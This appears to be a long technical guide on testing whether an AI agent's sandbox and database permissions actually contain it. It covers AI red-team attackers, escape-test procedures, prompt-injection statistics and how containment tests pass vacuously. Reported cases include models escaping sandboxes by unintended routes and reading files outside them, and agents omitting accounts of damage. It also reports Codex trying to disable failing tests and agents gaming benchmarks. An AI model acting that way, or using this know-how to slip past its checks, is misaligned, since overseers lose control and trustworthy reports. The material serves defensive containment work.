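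The main reason to use a model as the attacker is the range of ideas it tries. Marchand and colleagues were specialists building a sandbox to study escapes, yet during development models got out by four routes that the researchers had not intended. One relied on a flaw in software that the researchers had installed for a different task.

Running an AI attacker on every commit costs too much. A team that makes 40 commits a day and wants 300 attack attempts on each would pay about $12,000 a day. Supervision adds to this cost. OpenAI estimates that its automated monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

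When several protections are active, it is hard to tell which one stopped an AI attacker. After the July incidents, Anthropic deployed a classifier that blocks a model's action if it appears to be probing or escaping a test environment, then ends the task and alerts a person. If such a classifier stops the attacker, the run doesn't show whether the sandbox would have held. The team should record which component ended each attempt.

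A model is therefore best used to search for new attacks before a deployment or after a major change, while scripts rerun known attacks on every commit.

### Anthropic's procedure

In its August 2026 guidance for outside evaluators, Anthropic recommends having the model under test attack its own sandbox in two stages. The model first reviews the configuration without running anything, then tries to get out. People supervise closely, and the environment has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second sandbox. Evaluators instruct the model to stop and report if it escapes. Anthropic advises running this test at length because evaluators may later run an evaluation hundreds or thousands of times.

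The company could use the same order for the reporting agent. In the first stage, the model reads the setup script, the harness settings and the lists of roles and functions, then records every way it suspects the agent could write data. If one of these involves a specific command, the team can check it in seconds by sending the command through `run_as_agent`. In the second stage, the model gets the agent's own tools and a copy of the database filled with fake customers, on a network with no route out.

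Instructing the model to stop and report may not be enough. In the trials by Kaya and colleagues, agents often gave no usable account of the damage they had done. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, ranks it among the most capable the company has tested at completing covert side tasks undetected. A program should therefore use the administrator's connection to compare the tables after every step and end the run at the first changed row, whatever the model reports.

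Anthropic tells evaluators to confirm that a challenge has a solution, because agents that cannot complete a task often look for another way to do it. A containment test cannot meet this condition when the sandbox is sound, because there is no way out. An attacker that fails against the database may turn to the test equipment or the surrounding network, so the second sandbox is needed even when the first works perfectly. Telling the model that "I found no way to write" is an acceptable answer may also reduce the pressure to look elsewhere.

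### A weakness the attacker must find first

Before the team counts the attacker's failures as evidence of containment, it should check that the attacker can succeed. The team makes several copies of the deployment and plants a weakness in some of them, such as permission to insert rows into one rarely used table. A script confirms that each planted weakness works. The attacker gets all the copies in random order, with the same prompt and budget for each, and isn't told which ones have a weakness. If it misses the planted weaknesses, its failure to break out of the real configuration is little evidence that containment works.

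The planted weaknesses should vary in difficulty, because an attacker that finds an easy one has shown only that it would probably notice another easy one. Marchand and colleagues rated theirs from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need. Large models did well at levels 1 and 2. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of tries at level 3, and none of the models first tested succeeded at levels 4 and 5.

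The team should also make several tries at each weakness and keep the results separate. Suppose the attacker succeeds in 40% of tries overall. If it has a 40% chance on every try, ten tries will miss a given weakness with a probability of only

*0.6^10 ≈ 0.6%.*

But the attacker would get the same overall figure if it always found four of the ten weaknesses and never the other six. It would then miss 60% of the weaknesses no matter how many extra tries it had.

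### Why a model may fail without being contained

Models sometimes refuse to attack. Anthropic gave four of its models 61 sensitive but permitted security tasks, ten times each, and they helped in 96.9% to 99.7% of cases. They refused 83.6% to 90.7% of malicious requests. Newer models can differ. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, of the models compared, it helped with permitted tasks most often and refused malicious ones least often. An escape test can look like either kind of request, so the prompt should explain who authorised the test and what is in scope. The team should then check each transcript for real attempts to break out, because a run without any is inconclusive.

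A different model may also answer in place of the one the team chose. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as cyber-related, an older model, Opus 4.8, can answer instead. In one set of prompt injection tests, this happened to 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Requests to break out of a sandbox seem likely to trigger the same classifier, so a team might use the older model without knowing it. The team should log which model answered each request and discard any attempts by the wrong model.

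Some runs end too early. Marchand and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in the budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, raised the success rate by about the same amount. The team should record why each run ended, and tell the model to continue if it stopped with most of its budget unused. It can also give the attacker larger budgets on the copies with planted weaknesses. If the attacker is still finding more of them at the largest budget, its failures on the real configuration may only mean that the budget was too small.

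#### Recognising a test

A model may behave differently because it knows it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes its main evidence from Anthropic's audits of model behaviour. Investigators looked inside the models for signs that they regarded a situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. They found such signs in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how, or how much, this awareness changed what Mythos 5.2 did.

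An attacker model that is told to break out knows it is in some kind of test, so it might not try its hardest. Anthropic found little sign of Mythos 5.1 deliberately underperforming. The team can run its own check by giving the model two truthful prompts on the same planted weaknesses. One presents the work as a formal evaluation of the model, and the other as a security review of the database. If the model finds fewer weaknesses under one prompt, the team should not count its failures under that prompt.

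Disguising the test is less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment at the institute with an open-source agent called OpenClaw. Despite the researchers' countermeasures, the agent worked out from inside its sandbox which organisation was running it. It also inferred a human operator's identity.

#### A stronger model later

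The model playing the attacker may be weaker than the model the company deploys next. Within two months of the container study's publication, Marchand and colleagues had to update it because a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, performed so well that the benchmark could no longer measure its limits. They gave the newer models 100 million tokens per try and the original ones 2.5 million, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra tokens. Either way, the earlier scores of zero at levels 4 and 5 did not show that those containers were secure.

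The company should repeat the search with each new model before giving that model access to the real database. It should also use the strongest attacker it can obtain, even if the reporting agent runs on a small, cheap model. Someone who takes control of the agent through prompt injection could use a stronger model to plan the attack.

### Whether a model will escape and whether it can

Some evaluations instead measure how often a model leaves its sandbox without being told to. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and put something useful outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Anthropic now runs Siren on new Claude models before deployment.

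According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), Anthropic's Siren honeypot system has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, all inside a hardened outer sandbox. Attempts to reach outside fell by 68% to 96% when the prompt described the sandbox and its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked access.

That is a large improvement in behaviour, but the sandboxes were as weak as before. If a model doesn't try to leave, the test doesn't show whether the sandbox would have stopped it. The company may want to test both the reporting agent's behaviour and its sandbox, but it should record the results separately, because otherwise the effect of a better prompt could be mistaken for a stronger sandbox.

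### What 300 clean tries show

Suppose an attacker makes n independent tries, each with the same chance p of success, and all of them fail. The probability of this is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, such a clean record would be very unlikely. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the probability of a clean record falls to 5%:

*(1 − p)^n = 0.05*

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 300 clean tries, the upper bound is therefore about 1%.

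A 1% chance per run is high for an agent that runs often. Over 1,000 runs, the probability of at least one breach would be

*1 − 0.99^1,000 ≈ 99.996%.*

The true rate may be much lower than 1%, or zero. But 300 tries without a breach are too few to rule out a rate that would make a breach almost certain over many attempts.

Suppose the company wants the chance of any breach in 1,000 runs to stay below 5%. It then needs

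*1 − (1 − p)^1,000 < 0.05,*

which means that p must be below about 0.0000513, or one in 19,500. To establish that bound with 95% confidence, the team needs 3/0.0000513, or about 58,000 clean tries. At $1 each they would cost $58,000, and the company would need new ones after any change that might affect the rate.

#### Why repeated tries add less than they seem to

The calculation doesn't apply to a scripted probe of a fixed rule. If PostgreSQL rejects an INSERT because the agent's role lacks permission, it will reject the same INSERT every time under the same conditions. The team learns no more from 300 rejections than from one, so the 1% bound would be meaningless. Running the probe again the next day is still worthwhile, because somebody may have changed the permissions.

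An AI attacker's tries are rarely independent, even though they vary. They come from the same model, so they tend to start with the same ideas and share the same blind spots. One fault in the test setup can also invalidate all of them. Suppose the team reads its 300 transcripts and finds only 30 different approaches. If the database always responds to an approach in the same way, the team has at most 30 separate observations, and the bound rises from 1% to 10%. The team should count approaches as well as tries, and vary the model, prompt and starting information to produce more approaches.

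Even if the tries are independent, p only measures how often this attacker finds a way out. The way out itself may work every time, so once anyone finds it and writes it down, the chance of a breach on the next run could be close to 100%.

### Attacks that adapt

Prompt injection tests show how quickly an attacker's chance of success can grow with repeated attempts when the defence is a model's own judgment. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, from The Decoder, gives the figures for Opus 4.5, and Anthropic has since published figures for three newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 did much better than Opus 4.5. All the tests come from Gray Swan, a security company, but they use different attacks and scenarios, so the rows do not rank the models fairly. The last column shows the expected result if every attempt were independent and succeeded at the rate in the second column.

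| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.7 | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | About 10% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% after 15 | 8.6% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 5.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.5% |

The measured figures are lower than those calculated by assuming independent attempts, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If attacks succeed 20% of the time in five of 100 scenarios and never in the other 95, the average success rate is 1% per attempt. That average would suggest a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, but the attacker would succeed in only five of the 100 scenarios. An operator whose deployment resembles one of those five would still be almost certain to see an attack succeed within 100 attempts.

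The results also depend heavily on the attacker. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts against Opus 5 in each of 40 coding scenarios, and 2.68% of the attempts succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and 90.93% of its attempts succeeded in the same scenarios. Anthropic considers this second test highly permissive because Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the scenarios used for testing. But an operator who saw only the first figure would have greatly overestimated how well the model could resist a determined attacker.

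Fable 5.1 withstood the stronger attacker in all 2,826 requests that it answered directly. The 3/n rule would put its failure rate at no more than about 0.1%, but that bound isn't valid because the rule's assumptions don't hold here. Many of these requests came from the same scenarios, and a classifier had already diverted about 64% of all requests, perhaps including the most dangerous ones, to Opus 4.8.

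### Turning a finding into a test

A successful attack is more useful to the team than many failed ones because it can become a permanent test. Suppose the AI attacker changes an order through a view, which is a saved query that can be used like a table. Developers share views with the reporting agent through a script, `publish_view`, which should grant only SELECT but grants every permission. When someone writes to a simple view, PostgreSQL applies the change to the underlying table and, by default, checks the view owner's permission on that table instead of the caller's. The agent can therefore alter orders without permission on the orders table.

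The attacker's transcript has 60 steps, most of them dead ends. An engineer first replays its commands through `run_as_agent` on a fresh copy of the database, without the model, to confirm that they cause the breach. The engineer then removes commands one at a time, checking that the breach still occurs, until only the write to the view remains. Hypothesis shrinks failing inputs in a similar way.

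A test that repeated this exact command would protect one view. The engineer instead adapts the test for new functions so that it creates a new view in the way developers normally do. The setup and the attack become:

```python
# Setup: create a table and a view of it, then share the view.
owner.execute(f"CREATE TABLE {table} (note text)")
owner.execute(f"CREATE VIEW {view} AS SELECT note FROM {table}")
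publish_view(owner, view)             # the developers' own script

# Attack through the agent's own route.
codes = run_as_agent([
    "SET default_transaction_read_only = off",
    f"SELECT note FROM {view}",
    f"INSERT INTO {view} VALUES ('attack')",
])
```

The owner's control row also goes in through the view. The administrator's check and the verdict stay the same.

The engineer runs the test before repairing `publish_view`, and it should report a breach. After the repair, it should pass. The test then runs on every commit, needs no model and takes about as long as the other attack tests. As with functions, the team must also correct existing views and add views to its list of everything the agent can reach.

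The team should then search old transcripts for the same attack. One of Anthropic's partners caught Fable 5.1 using a flaw to read files outside its sandbox, then investigated and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had used it too. For the reporting agent, the team could search the database logs for writes to views to see whether any earlier model had changed orders this way.

Written records of attacks need care because other agents may read them. After the phishing exercise in February 2026, Anthropic employees shared the working prompt in an internal Slack channel, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The company added a distinctive marker to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. A coding agent working in the company's repository could also come across saved transcripts of attacks. The short test above contains only the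 database commands, so the team can keep the full transcript where its agents cannot read it.

Finally, the team should run the AI attacker again on the repaired system. The attacker may find another route, as agents did within 36 hours after OpenAI repaired its package server. The team can turn each new route into a test in the same way.

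## How do containment tests stop testing while still passing?

The test for views may now run on every commit for years, while the system around it keeps changing. Ordinary tests usually fail when something they depend on breaks. A test that checks whether the reporting agent can count March's late orders needs a working login, network and table, so if one of them breaks, the test fails and somebody investigates. An attack test passes when the agent's INSERT fails, and almost any breakage will make the INSERT fail, so a fault that should alert the team can be recorded as a pass.

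*Agent IDE*, a public copy of the Codex code that includes its change history, describes a breakage of this kind. On some of the Linux machines that run Codex's tests, the sandbox failed to start, so sandboxed commands failed immediately. One test checks that a user can interrupt a running command. It started `sleep 10`, which waits for ten seconds, but the command failed after 34 milliseconds, leaving nothing to interrupt. The developers changed this test and a few similar ones to run without the sandbox, which was reasonable because the tests were not about containment. On the same machines, an attack test that tried a forbidden write and checked only that the write failed would have passed without testing the rule against it.

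Logicians call a statement vacuously true when nothing meets its condition. A simple attack test in effect checks this statement:

*for every write w by the agent: (w reaches PostgreSQL) ⇒ (PostgreSQL refuses w)*

A containment test can pass because no write reaches PostgreSQL, even if the role being tested may write to every table. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (Xu, 2026) traces the formal study of such passes to 1997 work on automated verification by Beer and colleagues.

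The attack tests for the reporting agent avoid the simplest ways of passing without testing containment because they have a positive control and accept only error 42501 (insufficient privilege). Together these show that each test worked for the table and login it used, but not that the production system still uses the same ones.

### Tables and logins that production has stopped using

Suppose the shop's developers move all orders to a new table, `sales_orders`, but keep the old `orders` table for a program that still reads it. The hourly probe sends its harmless DELETE to `orders` and receives error 42501, as before. If somebody mistakenly let the agent delete rows from `sales_orders`, the probe will not detect it. Renaming `orders` would have been safer, because PostgreSQL would have reported a missing table and the probe would have been inconclusive.

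The team can guard against this by reading the list of tables from the live database at each run instead of keeping it in the test's code. They can also use the administrator's connection to check that the few most important tables are still in use. If the newest row in `orders` is three days old and the shop sells something every hour, the probe is attacking the wrong table.

A missing host causes the same problem in a network test. If somebody shuts down the outside test server, the agent's connections to it will fail whether or not a filter blocks them. The test should therefore require the server's log to show a new entry from the control machine and none from the agent.

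A test can also keep passing because it logs in with an outdated role. If the company gives the agent a new role but `run_as_agent` still uses the old one, the test checks a role that no agent uses any more.

To catch this, the test can compare its own login role with the roles used by the live agent's sessions, which an administrator can read from PostgreSQL's `pg_stat_activity` view. The company should also delete the old role once nothing needs it. Any test that still uses the role will then fail to log in and report an inconclusive result.

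### Timeouts that look like refusals

In February 2026, OpenAI's change 11245 gave more time to a Codex test that had been failing intermittently. The test runs a short command inside the Linux sandbox to confirm that `NoNewPrivs`, a setting that stops a program from gaining extra privileges, is on. Sometimes the command took slightly too long, and the sandbox stopped it with exit code 124.

The developers could see this timeout because the test needed the command to succeed. In an attack test, a timeout can easily be mistaken for a refusal. Shell scripts are especially prone to this error, since many treat every nonzero exit code as the same kind of failure. If a slow build machine made every attack time out, such a script could record them all as blocked.

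Besides treating timeouts as inconclusive, the team can run a permitted command, such as a write to the scratch directory, in the same environment with the same time limit. If that command regularly takes more than half the time limit, the limit is too short to tell a blocked attack from a slow one.

A timeout can also hide a real breach. Suppose the agent's INSERT waits because a migration has locked the table. The test times out after 20 seconds, and the administrator finds no new row. If the helper has left the agent's session open, PostgreSQL may still carry out the INSERT when the migration finishes. The test should therefore end the agent's session before checking the table.

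### Assertions that never run

A test can also pass because it never reaches its assertion, the line that compares the result with the expected one. *Rotten Green Tests* (Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues, 2019) gave such tests their name, green being the usual colour for a pass. The paper's tool, DrTest, reads the code to find every test that contains an assertion, directly or in a helper function, then runs the tests and records which assertions and helpers execute. It reports a test as rotten if the test passes without executing an assertion it contains.

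In mature projects written in the programming language Pharo, DrTest flagged 294 of 19,905 tests as rotten, or about 1.5%. Some had been rotten for at least five years.

An earlier report on the same work, by Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues (2018), also titled *Rotten Green Tests*, explains how individual tests had gone wrong:

- Ten tests of Pharo's compiler were meant to stop early if the source code was unavailable. Somebody had written the condition the wrong way round, so they stopped early whenever it was available.
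- A network test requested a web page and returned without checking anything if the server redirected it. The address did redirect.
- Five tests were meant to check how Pharo rewrites certain expressions while a program runs. A bug in the rewriting made the tests themselves return before their assertions.

The last case is the most worrying for containment because the fault the tests should have found also stopped them from finding it.

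Later studies found the same problem in other languages. *RTj* (Martinez, Etien and colleagues, 2019) searched 67 popular Java projects and found 427 rotten tests in 26 of them. In 253 of these tests, the assertion was in a branch that did not run. *Rotten green tests in Java, Pharo and Python* (Aranega, Delplanque and colleagues, 2021) examined about a hundred projects in each language and found rotten tests in all three. In Pharo and Python, some of the rotten tests had been hiding real bugs. None of these studies looked at containment tests, so the rates they found may not apply to those tests.

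One of the Java tests goes through a list and checks each item, but the list is always empty. A containment suite could easily contain the same mistake. Suppose a probe tries to delete from every table in the `public` schema, and the developers move all the tables to a schema called `shop`. The probe finds no tables, makes no attempts and passes. One extra line prevents this:

```python
tables = real_tables(admin)          # read from the live database
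assert len(tables) >= 12, f"INCONCLUSIVE: found only {len(tables)} tables"

for table in tables:
    codes = run_as_agent([
        "SET default_transaction_read_only = off",
        f"DELETE FROM {table} WHERE false",
    ])
    assert codes == ["00000", "42501"], f"{table}: {codes}"
```

DrTest also flags some tests that work as intended. In one, the code under test should raise an error, and the next line is an assertion that always fails, so the test reaches that line only if the error does not occur. Delplanque and colleagues count this as a false alarm. Many people would write an attack test the same way, with a failing assertion right after the attempted write. The assertion doesn't run if PostgreSQL refuses the write or if the connection is broken, so the two cases look alike. An attack test should instead end with an assertion that has to run for the test to pass, such as the comparison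 of codes above.

### Tests that do not run at all

The command for running the Linux sandbox's tests, `cargo test -p codex-linux-sandbox`, runs zero tests on other systems, according to change 11245. Rust's test runner treats an empty run as a success. In April 2026, another change to the Linux sandbox in OpenAI's repository gave the same command as verification. Its author was working on a Mac, so the command had probably tested nothing there. The shared build machines do run these tests on Linux, as the intermittent failures show. But a developer who reads "verified with `cargo test`" in a change's description may not know that the command could have run no tests.

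OpenAI uses a different sandbox mechanism on each operating system, so a test that skips Windows provides no evidence about the Windows sandbox, even if it passes on macOS and Linux.

#### Skips that hide the worst cases

The condition that stops a test from running may also weaken the protection, which would make the skip more serious than a random one. Xu measured a similar effect in an AI agent that builds interactive pages on request. Automated checks test each page in a browser but skip any that seem unsafe to test, and the system records the skip as a pass. Over four runs, the checks skipped 144 of 895 broken pages and only 1 of 972 acceptable ones.

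Let s be the share of broken pages that a check skips, and d the share it detects among those it does test. Overall, it detects

*(1 − s) × d ≤ 1 − s = 1 − 144/895 ≈ 0.84.*

Even a perfect check would therefore miss about 16% of the broken pages. The figures come from one system over a short period, and the four runs may include some of the same pages. A sandbox test could be biased in the same way if it skips machines where a sandbox component is missing, because those are the machines where the agent is most likely to be unprotected.

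Xu recommends recording three results for each check: it found a problem, it ran and found none, or it did not run. For the reporting agent, each attack test could write a record after its last assertion. A separate program then compares the records with a list of the tests that each platform requires:

```python
required = {
    ("agent_cannot_insert_rows", "server"),
    ("agent_cannot_insert_rows", "container"),
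    ("agent_cannot_write_outside_scratch", "server"),
    # and so on
}
finished = records_for(commit)       # written after each last assertion
missing = required - finished
assert not missing, f"NOT TESTED: {sorted(missing)}"
```

A simpler guard fails the build when the number of tests falls below a minimum. This would have caught the empty run on the Mac. The list of names also catches a change that removes one test and adds another, and a test that returns early but would still count as a pass.

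#### How long tests stay disabled

Developers often disable a failing test intending to restore it soon. *How Disabled Tests Manifest in Test Maintainability Challenges?* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2021) followed 3,017 disabled tests in 15 large Java systems over five years. By the end, developers had restored 30% and deleted 28%, while 41% were still disabled. The restored tests had been disabled for a median of 39 days, while those still disabled at the end had already been disabled for a median of 793 days.

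Flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, did worse. In a sample the researchers examined by hand, developers had disabled 42 tests for flakiness and restored only 7. Flakiness also tends to persist when nobody disables the test. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) found 62 flaky tests across 23 releases of Qiskit Terra, a library for quantum computing. Of these, 52 were flaky in more than one release, most commonly in five releases. Randomness is part of quantum computing, so other software may have fewer flaky tests. But containment tests that start sandboxes and open network connections have many reasons to be flaky too.

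Some teams use automatic code checks to prevent forgotten skips. SonarSource's rule *JUnit4 @Ignored and JUnit5 @Disabled annotations should be used to disable tests* flags any disabled Java test without a stated reason, because such a test "may never be reactivated". For a containment test, someone with the authority to accept the risk should also approve the skip and set an expiry date, after which the build fails. Until then, the claim the test was meant to check belongs on the company's list of untested claims.

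### A test copy that is stricter than production

Differences between a test copy and the live system tend to last only if they make the copy stricter, because every attack on the copy then fails, the tests pass and nobody has a reason to look. If the copy is more permissive, an attack succeeds there, the build fails and somebody corrects the copy.

A hurried repair can make the test copy of a database differ from the live one. Suppose a test fails on the copy because the agent can call a newly created function, and a developer revokes that default permission there by hand. The test now passes and the release goes ahead, but the live database still lets the agent call new functions. To prevent this, the team can rebuild the copy for every run from the same migrations and role scripts that production uses. Rebuilding removes the manual repair, so the test fails again until somebody adds the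 repair to a migration.

A test may also pass because the build machine's network is blocking the connection. If the company's build network has no internet access, the agent's container cannot reach the outside test server, even if the container's own filter is missing. A control machine in another part of the company can still connect, so the positive control works and the test passes. The control connection should instead come from the agent's host, outside the container. If the host can't connect either, the result is inconclusive.

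*linux sandbox* describes a fallback in Codex change 9250 that could create such a difference between Linux machines. With this fallback, Codex would skip its read-only mounts on a machine that denies user namespaces. An attempt to change `.git` would have failed, as it should, on a build machine that permits them, but that result would not have applied to a production machine that denies them. A rebuilt database would not help here. The team has to attempt the write on the production machine, for example in the check that runs each time the agent starts.

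### When an agent can change the tests

All of these faults can happen by accident. A coding agent can also disable a test on purpose, because its task is often to make the tests pass and disabling a failing one is a quick way to do it.

In *Agent IDE*, Bolin describes seeing this while using Codex to work on Codex's own code. Two of the tests start a small web server on the developer's machine. The sandbox correctly denied Codex the network access they needed, so they failed whenever Codex ran them. Codex sometimes tried to mark them `#[ignore]`, which tells Rust's test runner to skip them. Bolin notes that if nobody had been paying attention, one of these marks could have ended up in the code, "effectively disabling the test for everyone."

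Bolin's remedy, change 879, added the environment variable `CODEX_SANDBOX_NETWORK_DISABLED`. Codex sets it to 1 when it runs a command without full network access. If the two tests find the variable, they print a skip message and return. This removed Codex's reason to disable the tests, which still ran normally everywhere else.

But the remedy makes skipped tests harder to notice, because the runner counts a test that returns early as passed, whereas it counts ignored tests separately. The code in OpenAI's repository also checks only whether the variable exists, so a build machine that set it to 0 would still skip the tests.

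The two tests covered conversations with the model, not containment. But in August 2025, Bolin (2025) needed a second variable, `CODEX_SANDBOX`, so that Codex could run its own tests of the sandbox, including one that checks that `.git` is read-only. A later change, *make tests pass cleanly in sandbox*, gave more tests a shared command that makes them return success when they run inside a sandbox. This is convenient for everyday work, but if Codex weakens the sandbox by mistake and then runs the tests from inside it, some of the tests that might have found the mistake will pass without running.

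An agent can affect test results without changing the tests. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used an auditing tool called BenchJack to show that an agent can make many benchmarks report success without doing the work, often because the agent and its tests share an environment.

#### Keeping the tests out of the agent's reach

The company may well use a coding agent to maintain the shop's software, including the migrations that affect the reporting agent. That coding agent should not be able to edit the attack tests, the `run_as_agent` helper, the list of required tests or the build server's settings. The team can keep these in a separate repository that the coding agent can read but not change.

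Separate ownership slows legitimate work, since a developer who renames a table may have to wait for somebody else to update a test. The company can reduce the delay by letting anyone, including the coding agent, propose a new attack test, and requiring a second person's approval only to remove, skip or loosen one. The approver should also check for less obvious ways of loosening a test, such as a longer list of excluded files or a lower minimum count.

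The coding agent can still run the tests in its own sandbox for quick feedback, but those results shouldn't determine whether a change goes live. For that decision, the build server fetches a fresh copy of the tests and runs them on a machine the agent cannot reach.

The reporting agent needs a similar separation, because `run_as_agent` receives its result codes from inside the agent's environment. A damaged or altered tool there could return 42501 for a command it never sent. The administrator's query would not reveal this, because the table would have no new row either way. PostgreSQL can include the error code in its own log, so the test can look for the refusal there and match it to the unique name of the test's table. The verdict then depends only on the log and the administrator's query, neither of which the agent can change.

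Containment requires that the coding agent cannot disable an attack test, and the team can test this like any other containment claim. A script uses the coding agent's credentials to try to push a commit that marks a harmless sample test as skipped. The repository should reject the commit for lack of permission but accept the same commit from a maintainer's account.

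## How can a team check that its tests would still catch a breach?

Tests that an agent can't reach may still miss a breach, and the most direct way to check is to break a protection on purpose. The team copies the reporting agent's deployment, gives the agent's role permission to insert rows in the copy, and runs the suite. If every test passes, the suite would also miss that mistake in production.

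Software engineers call this mutation testing, and each weakened copy is a mutant. The suite catches a mutant if a test fails because of the change; otherwise the mutant survives. Richard Lipton proposed the idea in a student paper in 1971, and *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) made it widely known. DeMillo and colleagues argued that tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones. If so, a team can learn a lot from small, single changes.

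Later evidence mostly supports them. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) cites a study of 357 real faults in five applications. The study linked 73% of the faults to mutants that common tools generate, but 17% had no link to any mutant.

### Mutants of access policies

In *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies* (2007), Martin and Xie applied mutation testing to 11 policies in XACML, a standard language for access rules. Their program made 906 mutants, each a copy of a policy with one change. Some changes turned a rule's "deny" into "permit" or the reverse, while others made a rule apply to every request. They sent the same requests to the original policy and to each mutant, and counted a mutant as caught if any of its answers differed from the original's.

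| Requests | Mutants caught, average over 11 policies |
|---|---|
| 50 random requests | 47% |
| A selection of these that reached the same parts of the policy | 38% |
| Requests generated to reach each rule | 59% |

The third set had an advantage because its generator flipped rules, which was also one of the ways of making mutants. In one extreme case, none of the random requests matched any rule in the policy, so they caught 0 of 82 mutants, while the generated requests caught 79.

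Reaching every rule was not enough either. On another policy, the random requests reached every rule but missed 83 of 148 mutants.

A containment suite mainly needs mutants that let the agent do more, since ordinary feature tests should catch a change that wrongly denies something. *Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013) has separate mutants for turning a prohibition into a permission and for the reverse. It also has one that tests a policy's default rule, which applies when no other rule does. For the reporting agent, the closest equivalent is a mutant that restores every role's right to call new functions.

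### Twenty mutants of the reporting agent

The company might start with 20 mutants, each with one protection removed:

| Protection | Changes, one per mutant | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Table permissions | Grant INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE or TRUNCATE on `orders` | 4 of 4 |
| Defaults for new objects | Let the agent call new functions, write to new tables or write to new views | 3 of 3 |
| Other database permissions | Let the agent call `recalculate_totals`, reset the order counter or create temporary tables | 2 of 3 |
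| Identity | Add the agent to the owners' group, or log it in as the owner | 2 of 2 |
| Files | Make the templates folder writable, make the settings folder writable, or let the file tool follow links out of scratch | 2 of 3 |
| Network | Open a route to the internet or to another internal server | 1 of 2 |
| Startup and tools | Start without the sandbox, ignore a failed mount, or accept undeclared tools | 3 of 3 |

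A program can run them all in the same way:

```text
build a copy, change nothing, run the suite
every test must pass                          # else stop

for each mutant:
    build a fresh copy
    remove one protection
    confirm from outside that it is gone      # else the mutant is invalid
    run the suite
    caught if a test fails for the expected reason
    destroy the copy
```

The run on an unchanged copy is essential. Hill once got a perfect score of 119 out of 119 because two tests were already failing before the program changed anything. The suite therefore failed every time, and the program counted every mutant as caught.

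The reason a test fails also matters, because a change can break the deployment and make the tests inconclusive. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, studied a program that checks agents' tool calls against a policy. The test suite detected 76 of 149 mutants of the code that passes calls to the policy check. In 55 of those 76, the system produced no decision, mostly because the mutant had deleted a required field. These failures were safe, but they are weak evidence that the suite would detect a wrong decision.

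#### What the score means

The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite catches:

*17 / 20 = 85%*

Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can catch them. For example, if the setup script still contained the revocation for one schema, which never had any effect, deleting that line would change nothing. The team should leave such equivalent mutants out of the calculation. If one of the three survivors were equivalent, the score would be 17/19, or about 89%.

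The score depends on which mutants the team chose, so it is not the probability that the suite would catch the next breach. If the team added 20 more grants on individual tables and the suite caught them all, the score would rise to 37/40, or 92.5%, even though the tests had not improved. The score is most useful for comparing results over time on the same set of mutants.

Mutation testing also cannot show that a protection is missing, because it only changes code that already exists. Hill's program checks bundles of evidence for claims about AI agents, and its tests eventually caught all 143 mutants. The program still accepted a bundle containing a link to a file outside the bundle, because it had no check to reject such links.

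Before that work, the program's tests were much weaker. The program had 112 places where it could refuse a bundle. Hill disabled them one at a time, and the tests detected only 37 of these changes. A set of 16 altered bundles, made to show that the program could refuse, detected just 10 of the 112 on its own. Hill and Shaw each tested a system they had built themselves, so their figures may not be typical.

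Hill then tried two ways of improving the tests. Fixing four known vulnerabilities and adding an altered bundle for each barely changed the score, which went from 37 of 112 to 39 of 119. Writing a test for each untested refusal raised the score to 112 of 119. Hill acknowledges that much of that gain was inevitable, because each new test targeted a particular mutant. But the first result suggests that a team that writes tests only for past breaches may leave most of its protections untested.

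### Why three mutants survived

The company had decided to forbid changes to sequences, but the mutant that lets the agent reset the order counter survived because nobody had written a test for it. Listing the functions the agent can call doesn't reveal the problem, because every role can call PostgreSQL's `setval` function. Whether the call succeeds depends on the agent's permissions on the sequence. The team adds a test in which the agent calls `setval` on every sequence in the copy. The test should fail on the mutant and pass on the unchanged copy.

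The open route to the internet went undetected because of a vacuous pass. The outside test server had moved to a new numeric address. The positive control still worked because the control machine looked the server up by name. The agent's environment doesn't allow name lookups, so its attempt by name failed. Its second attempt failed because it used the old numeric address, where nothing answered. The agent could have connected to the new address, but the test didn't try it. The team changes the script to look up the current address at each run and use it for both the control and the attack.

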